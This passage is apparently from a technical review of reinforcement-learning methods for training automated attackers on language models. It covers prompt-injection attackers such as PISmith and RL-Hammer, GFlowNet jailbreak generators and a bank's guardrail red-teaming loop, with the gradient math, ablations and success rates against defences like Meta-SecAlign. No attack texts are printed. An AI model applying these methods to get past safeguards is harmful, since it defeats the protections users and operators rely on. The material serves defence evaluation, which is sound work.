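The arithmetic doesn't support this. With one success in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The seven failures add up to −2.65, which has the same total weight as the success. The two sides balance in any group, because subtracting the mean makes the advantages add up to zero.

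By other measures, the success dominates. If the scores are equally long and unrelated to one another, each attack adds to the squared length of the update in proportion to the square of its advantage, so the success adds seven times as much as the seven failures combined. If the failures were all the same text, their contributions would align perfectly, but together they would only match the success. The difference in useful signal is larger still. At p = 0.01, the success's expected contribution in the direction of ∇p is 99 times that of the seven failures combined.

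*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the part of the update that comes from successful attacks is an average over the successes in the group. With only one success there is no averaging, so the update reinforces everything in that text, including parts that had nothing to do with why it worked. Giving the success more weight amplifies this noise along with the signal.

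A better argument for boosting successes is that it partly corrects an imbalance between the reward and the other training terms. A KL penalty or a bonus for variety acts on every group, while the reward acts only on groups with mixed results. When only 8 groups in 100 have any reward signal, the other terms can easily outweigh it across the batch.

### Reweighting as a deliberate bias

PISmith multiplies the advantages of successful attacks and leaves those of failed attacks unchanged. The multiplier falls linearly from 5, when hardly any attacks in the group succeed, to 1, when half of them do. In a group of eight attacks, it is 4 for one success, 3 for two and 2 for three. The lone success in the example therefore gets an advantage of 10.6, while each failure stays at −0.38.

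The advantages no longer add up to zero. A success now outweighs a failure by 28 to 1 instead of 7 to 1, as it would if the baseline were 1/29 instead of the group mean of 1/8. When successes are rarer than one per group, a lower baseline reduces noise a little, because the failures add mostly scatter. But they add only a seventh to the squared length of the update, so the reduction is small. Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline can also lead to settling too early.

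A lemma from Davis and Recht shows what kind of bias this introduces. Suppose an attack's weight depends only on whether it succeeded and on how many of the other attacks in its group did. Hold that second number fixed at j, and let the weight be u_j after a success and v_j after a failure. Successes have total probability p and failures 1 − p, so the expected contribution is

u_j ∇p + v_j ∇(1 − p) = (u_j − v_j) ∇p.

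Averaging over j gives a multiple of ∇p. PISmith's weights have this form, so for any single task the expected update points in the right direction and only its length changes. The bias appears when the attacker trains on several tasks together, because the length depends on each task's difficulty. For groups of eight, the next table shows the weight of a gain in success rate on one task relative to an equal gain on a task with a 50% success rate.

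| Success probability p | Mean subtracted only | Group normalisation | Group normalisation with PISmith's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The reweighted estimator gives more weight to tasks on which attacks rarely succeed. That is a substantial bias if the aim is to maximise the average success rate, but it suits an evaluator looking for a first weakness in every part of a system. It also removes most of the extra weight that group normalisation gives to tasks the attacker has nearly mastered. However, it can also amplify the judge's mistakes. On a task where no attack works, every apparent success is an error by the judge, and those errors get the largest multiplier.

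### Keeping the attacks varied

PISmith's other component is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the attacker's choice of words, as in curiosity-driven red teaming. In the standard GRPO run, this randomness collapsed while the average reward stayed near zero. Yin and colleagues explain that the attacker reinforced the few texts that had happened to work and stopped producing others before it found an approach that worked widely.

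The bonus changes the objective and doesn't reduce variance. If anything, it adds some, since more varied attacks have more varied scores. Its purpose is to make each query a separate attempt. If an attacker writes 15 unrelated attacks that each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 14% chance that at least one succeeds. If it writes the same attack 15 times and the target always responds in the same way, the chance is still 1%.

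When rewards are sparse, a plain entropy bonus has no reward to oppose it, so it makes the attacker's word choices more and more random until the output is gibberish. PISmith therefore applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a limit, and makes it stronger when the average reward is low.

The bonus also replaces the KL penalty, which is the sum of a term that rewards entropy and a term that keeps the attacker close to its starting point. Yin and colleagues keep only the entropy term. They reason that an ordinary language model knows little about effective injections and that the attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else.

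### The ablation

Yin and colleagues trained each variant on 100 question-answering examples from one dataset and tested it on all 13 benchmarks, which include summaries, retrieved web passages and long documents. The success rates are for a single attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

| Training method | Entropy bonus | Reweighted successes | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | no | no | 5% |
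| PISmith without the entropy bonus | no | yes | 9% |
| PISmith without the reweighting | yes | no | 57% |
| PISmith | yes | yes | 87% |

On its own, the reweighting added 4 points, while the entropy bonus added 52. With the bonus in place, the reweighting added another 30. We would expect this pattern if the attacker had too few successes to learn from. A larger weight on successes can't help an attacker that has none, and it may speed up the collapse of one that has found only a few.

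The 30 points are harder to interpret. Early in training, most groups that contain a success contain exactly one, so the multiplier is nearly the same for all of them and works much like a higher learning rate for the reward or a weaker entropy bonus. The ablation has no run that replaces the multiplier with either of those changes, so it can't show whether favouring rare successes matters in itself. The standard GRPO run also keeps the KL penalty, which is a third difference from the full method. If each figure comes from one training run, the gap between 5% and 9% may be due to chance, but the larger gaps are very unlikely to be.

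### Adding an easier target

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, had already run into the same problem and dealt with it differently. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, also uses GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1. When they trained it only on a well-defended target, its reward stayed close to zero. Training on an easy target first and then switching didn't work either, because by then the attacker had specialised in attacks that failed on the defended one. But they noticed that midway through training on the easy target, some attacks also happened to work on the defended model.

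RL-Hammer therefore trains against two targets from the start, an easy one (an undefended Llama model) and Meta-SecAlign-8B. It sends every attack to both, and the reward is the fraction of targets on which the attack succeeds. The untrained attacker succeeded on 25% of attempts against the Llama model and on none against Meta-SecAlign-8B. At a 25% success rate, about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, so nearly every group gives a gradient.

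At first, that gradient increases the average success rate over both targets almost entirely by improving attacks on the easy one, which is the wrong objective. The method works only if some of the techniques that defeat the easy target also make success on the defended one a little more likely. Once attacks on the easy target nearly always succeed, group normalisation makes the gradient depend mostly on success against the defended target. Suppose seven attacks in a group earn 0.5 for defeating the easy target alone and one earns 1 for defeating both. After normalisation, their advantages are −0.38 and 2.65, the same as they would be without the easy target.

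An attacker trained only on the easy Llama model succeeded on 43% of test cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is built on the same model, but on none against GPT-4o. Training on both targets raised both rates to 98%. Wen and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty, after finding that even a small one kept the reward well below its maximum.

A toy experiment supports the idea of starting from something easier. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find paths through star-shaped graphs, which it could not do at first. Rewards for intermediate steps, finer credit assignment and an objective that encourages varied answers all failed. Adding graphs half the size to the training data worked, with no change to the algorithm. Adding even easier graphs did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that were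 useless on the large ones. But the model did learn the hard task from a mix of all the available sizes, so one need not know the right difficulty in advance.

Their failed attempt to encourage variety is consistent with the PISmith result, because their model never solved a large graph, whereas crude injections already worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B a few percent of the time. Encouraging variety helps when successes are rare, but not when they are practically impossible for the model.

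Yin and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with the same attacker model and training data as PISmith, and it averaged 48% over the 13 benchmarks, compared with PISmith's 87%. They suggest that the two targets pull the attacker in different directions. The individual benchmarks point to a more specific weakness in how well RL-Hammer's learning carried over to other tasks, though it had clearly overcome the sparse rewards. It scored 78% to PISmith's 94% on the dataset that supplied the training examples, but 1% to 61% on questions about long documents where the user also demands a bare answer. The two methods were almost equal against Meta-SecAlign-8B (98% and 99%) on InjecAgent, a benchmark for models that use tools, where both had trained on matching data.

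More varied training data might close part of the gap. Adding 200 examples from two other datasets raised PISmith's average from 87% to 99%, but Yin and colleagues did not try this with RL-Hammer.

### Larger groups and graded rewards

The simplest response to groups in which every attempt fails is to make the groups larger, but even 16 attempts can be too few. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that, in training on reasoning problems with 16 attempts each, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early on and about 35% still were at the end. The share would probably be higher against a strong defence.

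With a fixed number of queries, larger groups don't produce more successes. At a 1% success rate, 240 queries yield 2.4 successes on average, whether they are split into 30 groups of 8 or 16 groups of 15. The second arrangement has fewer empty groups only because it has fewer groups. Even in groups of 8, nearly every success can be compared with failures in its group, so larger groups only make the baseline slightly steadier.

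Discarding empty groups and resampling has the same limit. At p = 0.01 and K = 8, it takes about 13 groups, or 103 queries, to get one with a success, and a single success takes 100 queries on average anyway. Moving queries to tasks of medium difficulty would be better, since *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that a group gives the strongest gradient when half its attempts succeed. Yin and colleagues object that a strong defence leaves hardly any such tasks, though RL-Hammer in effect creates them by changing the target.

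Graded rewards are more promising because they can distinguish between failed attacks. *What Broke & Why* recommends them for groups in which every attempt gets the same result. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer use a reward based on comparisons because random attempts almost never earn a binary reward. RL-Hammer's half-reward for defeating one target is also a simple graded reward. In its ablation, an all-or-nothing reward made training much slower and the final attacks much weaker.

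But a grade helps only if failed attacks with higher grades are closer to succeeding. Wen and colleagues gave attacks partial credit for following the required output format. The attacker soon perfected the format and neglected the attack, even when the credit was small, because group normalisation magnifies small differences. In a group where every attack fails, a format credit of 0.1 counts as much as a real success would have. Such side rewards therefore steer the attacker more when more groups contain no successes.

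The entropy bonus and the easier target therefore have a stronger justification than larger groups because both raise the number of useful outcomes per query. The bonus requires a success rate that is low but not negligible. The easier target can help even when the success rate starts at zero, provided the two targets share weaknesses. An attacker could combine PISmith and RL-Hammer.

### What a low success rate says about a defence

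According to Wen and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign was considered a strong defence because attacks on it succeeded at most 2% of the time on several benchmarks for tool-using agents. RL-Hammer reached a 99% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly concludes that attackers who adapt to a defence get past it when developers have trained it on known attacks. The earlier figures were accurate for the fixed set of texts used to test the model, but an attacker trained on the model's replies soon produces texts outside that set.

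The 5% that standard GRPO achieved is easier to misread because it came from an adaptive attacker. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that Meta-SecAlign-8B withstands attacks trained with reinforcement learning. The defence would have looked strong because the attacker had received too few rewards to learn from.

Newer defences may look stronger than they are because attackers trained against them rarely succeed and so have little to learn from. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that limits how much each part of a model's attention draws on untrusted text. On GPT-OSS-20B, RL-Hammer's best success rate was 10% against this defence, compared with 85% against SecAlign training. The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign and then transferred. An attacker trained directly against the new defence reached only 3%, although direct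 practice should have helped. It succeeded on 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the other attacker, and Shilov and colleagues think sparse rewards are the likely reason it did worse. It also had an easier target to learn from during training, so adding one does not fully solve the problem. An attack with access to the model's weights succeeded half the time, using about three times the compute it needed against SecAlign. The defence is a real improvement, but 10% is a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed against it.

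The same caution applies to *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports that RL-Hammer succeeded less than 20% of the time against its defended model and more than 60% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Such figures can change with the attacker's training. In Yin and colleagues' tests against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step office and banking tasks, PISmith succeeded 24% of the time, and 52% after training on a broader set of tasks.

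An evaluator can check for this problem by recording the attacker's success rate during training and the share of groups whose rewards were all the same, which *What Broke & Why* advises logging from the first step. If many groups had varied rewards, a low final success rate is evidence about the defence, but if almost none did, it is mainly evidence about the attacker.

Some defences may leave no successful attack to find, but PISmith succeeded at least 49% of the time against each of seven filters and prompting defences. The two that held it to about half also made the target worse at its ordinary work. Those defences try to recognise or discourage injected instructions, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. Other systems restrict what an agent may do with untrusted text, whatever the text says. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these with a language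 model that rewrites injections after seeing which ones worked. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the success rate at or below 11% for every type of user request. ROPE and a fourth system, CaMeL, track where information comes from, so rewording an injection doesn't help if their rules are correct. But CaMeL also caused the largest loss of ordinary usefulness on four of the five models tested.

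Ma and colleagues also ran two reinforcement-learning attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, but allowed each only as many queries as six rounds of their own method used. Such a small budget disadvantages an attacker that must find a rare success before it can learn, so the two attackers' low success rates are weak evidence of how well those defences would withstand longer training.

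## Attackers trained for variety: comparing attacks in pairs

The attackers described so far maximise expected reward, and those that stay varied do so because of an added term, such as an entropy bonus or a novelty reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim. It should produce each attack x with a probability proportional to its reward,

π(x) = R(x)/Z, with Z = Σ R(x),

where R(x) is positive and the sum runs over all possible attacks. If only three attacks existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the attacker should use them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. An attacker that maximises expected reward would use only the best one.

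If the attacker follows this aim literally, most of its attempts can be useless, because bad attacks vastly outnumber good ones. Suppose a million useless attacks each have a reward of 0.01 and a thousand good ones each have a reward of 0.9. The total rewards are 10,000 and 900, so 92% of the attacker's attempts would be useless. GFlowNet attackers can avoid this by raising the judge's score to a power. With the tenth power, the useless attacks' total probability becomes negligible, and the good ones are still equally likely.

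Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, first trained attackers this way. Their reward combines the judge's toxicity score with the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the attack, which penalises gibberish. For comparison, they trained a REINFORCE attacker against Google's Gemma 2B. It succeeded on 98% of attempts by writing nearly the same prompt every time, and its prompts failed every time on nine of the ten other models. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded 12% of the time at first. Lee and colleagues then collected the high-reward attacks it had found during training and retrained the original model to imitate them equally. This raised the success rate to 85%, and between 23% and 77% of the attacks worked on each of the ten other models.

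Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied the same two stages in English and Turkish. In one test, the success rate rose from 8% to 79%. The Turkish attacks were more alike than the English ones, and they lost much more of their success against a larger version of the target. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this loss to their lack of variety.

### A baseline hidden in the loss

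If π(x) equals R(x)/Z, then log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) is zero for every attack. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a loss that squares this quantity:

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))².

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Training therefore adjusts log Z as an extra parameter, along with the attacker's weights.

Let u(x) = log R(x) − log π(x), so that the loss is (u(x) − log Z)². Since R(x) does not depend on θ, the gradient of u(x) is −s(x), where s(x) is the score. Gradient descent then moves the attacker in the direction

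2 (u(x) − log Z) s(x).

This is a score-function estimate with u(x) as the reward and log Z as the baseline. The −log π(x) term in u(x) encourages variety by rewarding rare attacks, as an entropy bonus does. Maximising the average of u(x) is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to the desired distribution R/Z.

For attacks freshly sampled from the attacker, a wrong log Z adds noise but no bias, as Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) prove in *GFlowNets and variational inference*. They also show that gradient descent turns log Z into a running average,

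log Z ← (1 − η) log Z + η ū,

where ū is the batch average of u(x) and η depends on the learning rate. Like any running average, it can lag. A 20-token attack might have a log-probability of −40, which puts u(x) near 40. If log Z starts at 0 and η is 0.01, it has covered only 63% of that distance after 100 updates. As with any baseline, the added noise grows with the square of the error.

Once the attacker has reached the desired distribution, u(x) equals log Z for every attack. If the value used for log Z is correct, every advantage is then zero and the noise disappears. If it is wrong, noisy updates keep changing the attacker even though it has already reached that distribution.

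The error also affects variety. The loss pushes each sampled attack towards a probability of R(x)/Z, using the learned Z. If that Z is 20 times too small, each attack's target is 20 times its proper share. Probabilities must add up to 1, so attacks that should make up only 5% of the total can fill the whole distribution. With fresh samples, the extra pushes cancel on average. But a batch contains few attacks, and those it reinforces appear more often in later batches. Chung and colleagues found this danger with low baselines. GFlowNet attackers also reuse old attacks from a replay buffer. The average score of those attacks is not zero, so an error in log Z does bias their updates.

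### How the constant cancels

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove log Z by comparing two attacks:

L(x₁, x₂) = (u(x₁) − u(x₂))² = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

The constant would appear in both terms of the difference, so it cancels. The loss depends only on whether the ratio of the two probabilities matches the ratio of the two rewards. If the attacker samples x₁ and x₂ independently, the expected loss is

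E[u(x₁)²] − 2 E[u(x₁)] E[u(x₂)] + E[u(x₂)²] = 2 Var(u).

The variance of u(x) is zero only if u(x) has the same value c for every attack. Then π(x) = R(x)/e^c, and because probabilities sum to 1, e^c must equal Z. The pairwise loss therefore has the same optimum as trajectory balance, but it doesn't require an estimate of Z.

The descent direction for one pair is

2 (u(x₁) − u(x₂)) (s(x₁) − s(x₂)).

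Each attack's value of u is the baseline for the other. Apart from a factor of 4, this is the leave-one-out estimate for two samples, with u as the reward.

In the following example, attack A has twice the reward of attack B but is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward R | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| log R | −0.11 | −0.80 |
| log π | −20 | −24 |
| u = log R − log π | 19.89 | 23.20 |
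| Advantage if log Z = 0 | 19.89 | 23.20 |
| Advantage if log Z = 30 | −10.11 | −6.80 |
| Advantage from the pair | −3.31 | 3.31 |

The pairwise loss is 3.31², or 10.9. Its gradient makes A less likely and B more likely, and the loss reaches zero when A is twice as likely as B. An attacker that maximised expected reward would favour A instead. With log Z at 0, trajectory balance makes both attacks more likely, and with log Z at 30 it makes both less likely. At log Z = 0, the average squared advantage is 467, about 43 times as large as with the pairwise loss.

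Kwon and colleagues compare every pair in a batch of 12 attacks, which gives 66 pairs. For N attacks, the sum over all pairs simplifies to

Σ (u_i − u_j)² = N Σ (u_i − ū)².

Comparing all pairs is therefore the same as subtracting the batch mean. The extra arithmetic takes less than a millisecond in a training step of more than four seconds, and it needs no extra queries.

### The same estimator before red teaming

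Richter, Boustati and colleagues had already derived this estimator in *VarGrad* (2020) for variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. Their log-variance loss is ½ Var(u) in the notation used here. They proved that its gradient equals the gradient of the KL divergence, and that estimating it from a sample gives exactly the leave-one-out estimator. The proof requires the sampling distribution to stay fixed during differentiation. θ affects both u(x) and which attacks the attacker samples, but the software must differentiate only through u(x).

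Richter and colleagues also compared the batch average with the baseline that minimises variance. Under some conditions on the two distributions, the relative gap between these baselines is small when the KL divergence is very large or close to zero, which roughly corresponds to the beginning and end of successful training.

However, a fresh batch average isn't always better than a running one. When Whitammer and colleagues trained several related methods to sample from a grid with four peaks, a running average worked better in most cases. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats the two as different ways of updating the same control variate.

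*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) applied the VarGrad form of trajectory balance to large-scale language-model training. Its system, TBA, has several "searchers" that generate texts and collect rewards, and one "trainer" that updates the model. The searchers use slightly outdated copies of the model and put their results in a shared buffer, so neither the searchers nor the trainer have to wait for the other. Trajectory balance suits this arrangement because its optimum does not depend on how the texts were generated, as long as every text has some chance of appearing.

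The red-teaming experiments with TBA used the models and trainer of Lee and colleagues, without the imitation stage. In one experiment, a GPT-2 model attacked another GPT-2 model. In the other, a one-billion-parameter Llama model attacked an eight-billion-parameter one. Each TBA run made 5,000 updates with batches of 128 attacks. In the table, GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time, and variety is the average cosine distance between attacks.

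| Attacker | Method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Original GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 96.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama | Original GFlowNet | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Llama | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 98.1% | 0.35 |

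TBA was about seven times as fast as the original, but it used four to eight times as many GPUs. For the Llama attacker, it used 22% more GPU-hours than the original. For GPT-2, the four-GPU run used 43% fewer GPU-hours, but its attacks were much less varied. Adding searchers recovered some of the variety but took much more compute, and even the run with 64 GPUs did not match the original's variety.

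This experiment provides little evidence about the baseline, because it is unclear whether the red-teaming runs used VarGrad. Bartoldson and colleagues say they put the VarGrad loss into their trainer for the other two tasks, mathematics and summarisation. For red teaming, they say they added asynchrony to the existing trajectory-balance trainer, which learns log Z. They acknowledge that trajectory balance can have high gradient variance because it assigns one error to a whole text, and they used 20 samples per prompt instead of the usual four or so to reduce that variance.

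### Noisy rewards and dropped pairs

The same attack can receive different rewards on different attempts because the target's replies vary. If this variation adds noise with variance τ² to each log reward, the difference between two log rewards has noise with variance 2τ². Kwon and colleagues worry that comparing attacks in pairs amplifies the noise in this way.

The noise variance doubles only for a single pair. In a batch of 12, each attack's effective baseline is the average of the other 11, which adds τ²/11 to the noise variance. That is an increase of 9% instead of 100%.

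Taking logarithms of noisy rewards causes a different problem. An attack that earns 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half has an average reward of 0.455, but its average log reward corresponds to a reward of only 0.095. If the attacker queries the target once per attack, both trajectory balance and the pairwise loss treat this attack as if its reward were 0.095. Lee and colleagues define their reward as an average of logarithms, so this is the objective they intend. Kwon and colleagues define theirs as the average toxicity score, so for them it is a bias against unreliable attacks, and comparing pairs does not remove it.

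To limit the noise, Kwon and colleagues drop every pair whose log rewards differ by no more than a threshold, which they set to 0.5. A pair then counts only if one reward is more than 1.65 times the other. They call this noisy gradient pruning.

Pruning leaves the optimum unchanged if the remaining pairs link all the attacks, directly or through other attacks. At zero loss, u(x) is equal for the two attacks in each remaining pair, so it is equal for all attacks, and π(x) is again proportional to R(x). For example, two equally good attacks that are not compared with each other must still have equal probabilities if each is compared with the same failed attack.

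A batch is guaranteed to stay connected if its highest and lowest log rewards differ by more than twice the threshold. Every other attack then differs by more than the threshold from at least one of these extremes, and so do the extremes from each other. With a threshold of 0.5, the highest reward has to be more than 2.7 times the lowest, so one clear success and one clear failure are enough. When Kwon and colleagues raised the threshold to 1, pruning dropped no more than 30% of pairs and every batch stayed connected.

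The guarantee fails when the rewards are closer together. If the only attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, no pair remains, and the attacker could use one of them all the time without penalty. Kwon and colleagues saw something similar with an extreme threshold of 7, which left the success rate about the same but greatly reduced the number of distinct attacks.

Even when pruning leaves the optimum unchanged, it biases the gradient during training. An attack's effective baseline becomes the average over attacks whose rewards differ enough from its own. This baseline depends on the attack itself, which violates an assumption of the proof that baselines add no bias. The guarantee that the optimum is unchanged also assumes that the attacker can reach zero loss. A real language model can only approximate the desired distribution, and pruning changes which approximation training produces.

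Pruning may also remove less noise than expected, because the noise affects which pairs are kept. Suppose two attacks have the same true reward and each log reward has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Pruning at 0.5 drops 76% of such comparisons, but the remaining 24% have the largest errors and contain 71% of the squared noise.

### From 18 distinct attacks to 134

Kwon and colleagues tested their method on a small scale. The attacker and the target were both Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3 served as the judge. Each trained attacker wrote 1,024 prompts. A prompt counted as successful if its toxicity score, averaged over five replies, was above 0.5. To count distinct attacks, they grouped successful prompts with similar meanings and counted the groups. The table gives averages over three trials.

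| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity rewards | 37% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Three of the attackers succeed more than 90% of the time, but the number of distinct attacks ranges from 3 to 134. Jailbreak-R1 was at a disadvantage because Kwon and colleagues used its published version without retraining it against this target. The earlier GFlowNet also appears to lack the imitation stage, which greatly improved Lee and colleagues' results.

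The variety has practical value. When Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 23% of the time. When they trained it to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, the earlier GFlowNet succeeded on only 0.03% of attempts. Another judge, ShieldGemma, rated 94% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks successful. Stable-GFlowNet's lead was smaller on models it had not trained against. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, it found 35 distinct attacks, while the best competing method found 31.

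### What the matched ablation shows

The main comparison changes the reward as well as the loss. Lee and colleagues multiply the judge's score by the attack's probability under an ordinary language model, which steers the attacker toward common phrasings. Kwon and colleagues replace this factor with a filter that rejects an attack only if its least likely tokens are too improbable. With the older reward, the attacker found 14 distinct attacks when trained with trajectory balance and 20 when trained with the pairwise loss. The filter raised these counts to 67 and 108.

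The next table keeps the filter fixed and changes only the loss, so it is a much fairer test of the estimator.

| Loss | Distinct attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, learned log Z | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch mean as baseline | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median as baseline | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise loss | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise loss with pruning | 121 | 92.2% |

The count started at 14 attacks. The new reward multiplied it by almost five, the pairwise loss by a further 1.6, and pruning by a further 1.1. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from the change of reward. The better baseline still had a substantial effect, which was nearly the same size in all three versions without a learned log Z.

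Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise loss alone does no better than a batch mean or median. By the identity above, the batch-mean and all-pairs losses differ only by a constant factor, so their gradients point in the same direction. The 8.5-percentage-point difference in their reported success rates must therefore come from chance or from an implementation detail, such as the effective step size.

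This makes the benefit of pruning doubtful. Pruning raised the success rate by 9.3 points, hardly more than the gap between two equivalent losses. It also added 13 distinct attacks, equal to the standard deviation between trials of the full method. What appears to be the same full method scored 134 in the main comparison, 121 in the ablation and 107 in a comparison of ways to group the attacks. Kwon and colleagues argue that the pairwise form is valuable mainly because it makes pruning possible. That may be true, but showing it would take several runs of each version.

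The paper and its appendices do not measure gradient variance. The evidence that the pairwise loss reduces it is the derivation and several indirect results. The average reward rose faster in training than with the earlier GFlowNet, but that comparison also involves the new reward. In a separate molecule-generation experiment, trajectory balance failed to converge when the learned constant started at 0 but succeeded when it started at 10. This suggests that a poor starting value can ruin the baseline, and that better tuning might have narrowed the gap in red teaming too. Measuring the gradient's variance for a fixed attacker under each baseline would have tested directly whether the pairwise loss reduces it.

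If lower noise is the explanation, it helps variety here because the objective requires variety, which plain PPO's does not. The results with the older reward are consistent with this, since that reward concentrates the desired distribution on common phrasings and the better baseline added only six distinct attacks under it.

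## Noise from the target and the judge: red teaming a bank's guardrail

An attack's reward depends partly on chance, because the target may answer the same message differently and the judge may score the same answer differently. A baseline can't remove this noise, since it must not depend on the attack or the reply. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a training loop in which both this noise and the judge's mistakes matter. They work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and train an attacker against a financial-services guardrail, a set of filters that screen users' requests and a model's replies for breaches of policy.

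### One round of training

Each round starts with four goals, such as getting the guarded application to break a particular policy. The attacker, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b modified to refuse less, writes 12 attacks for each goal. The application answers the 48 attacks, and a scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy. The reward r is 1 minus this rating, and a rating below 0.25 counts as a break. A language model scores policy breaches, and the logged scores that Liu and colleagues analyse come from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Other goals use simpler scorers, such as text matching for leaked system prompts.

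The program then removes near-duplicate attacks, updates the attacker once and starts the next round with the new weights. Fifty rounds produce 2,400 attacks. Because the attacker uses each batch for only one update, it doesn't need PPO's probability ratio. The update is REINFORCE with a KL penalty and the advantage

A = (r − m)/(σ + 0.1),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same goal.

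### What the safeguards do to variance and bias

Graded scores make it less likely that all 12 rewards for a goal are equal, so fewer groups contribute nothing to the gradient estimate, and it varies less from round to round. But the attacker then maximises the average grade instead of the break rate. An attack that always earns 0.5 never counts as a break, but its average grade is higher than that of an attack that earns 1 on 40% of attempts and 0 on the rest.

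Adding 0.1 to σ keeps group normalisation from magnifying tiny differences in reward, which may be only judge noise. The table shows the advantage of the best attack in a group where the other 11 earn 0.

| Reward of the best attack | σ | Advantage without the floor | Advantage with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.276 | 3.32 | 2.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 3.32 | 0.09 |

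The floor also shrinks the signal from small but real progress. But if the aim is to maximise the average reward, the floor reduces a bias in group normalisation. Dividing by σ can give arbitrarily more weight to a goal whose rewards vary little. Since σ lies between 0 and 0.5, dividing by σ + 0.1 can weight one goal at most six times as heavily as another.

Clipping the advantages to between −4 and 4 is meant to stop one extreme reward from dominating an update, though it ignores part of that reward. With 12 attacks per goal, clipping has no effect, because the largest possible advantage in a group of K attacks is √(K − 1) without the floor, which is 3.32 for K = 12. With the floor, a lone success would need a group of 47 attacks to reach 4.

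The program drops a group if σ is below 0.001. Advantages in such a group are at most about 0.03, so the update loses almost no signal. The other groups gain weight, since the loss is averaged over the remaining attacks. If three of the four groups drop out, the last one counts four times as much. This keeps the signal from being diluted, but it gives extra weight to goals that share a round with hopeless ones. The KL penalty is averaged over the same attacks, so it can't outweigh the reward just because most groups have almost no signal, as it can in standard GRPO.

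Outages and unreadable scores add noise unrelated to an attack's quality. If a perfect attack goes unmeasured 10% of the time and each missing score counts as a reward of 0, its reward has a mean of 0.9 instead of 1 and a variance of 0.09. The program marks these cases as failures, so that an outage is never counted as a success, and then leaves them out of the update. Leaving them out adds no bias if outages occur at random, but some attacks may crash the application or produce unreadable scores more often than others. For example, an attack that gets a readable score only once in ten attempts, and succeeds on that attempt, would appear to have a 100% success rate.

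Two more steps change what the attacker learns. Removing near-duplicates gives a repeated attack less weight than its probability would, which biases the attacker towards variety. The loss averages the log-probability over each attack's tokens, which limits the noise from long attacks but keeps the length bias that Dr. GRPO removes.

Liu and colleagues report no runs with any of these safeguards removed, so their effects on training remain a matter of arithmetic.

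### Differences between attacks, and luck within them

Let m(x) be the average reward that attack x would earn over endlessly many replies and scores. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single reward is the sum of two parts:

Var(r) = V_a + V_t, with V_a = Var(m(x)) and V_t = E[Var(r | x)].

V_a measures how much attacks differ in quality, and V_t measures the randomness of the target and the judge for a fixed attack. Suppose half of the attacks succeed 8% of the time and the other half 48%. Then V_a is 0.04 and V_t is about 0.16, so about four fifths of the variance comes from the target and the judge.

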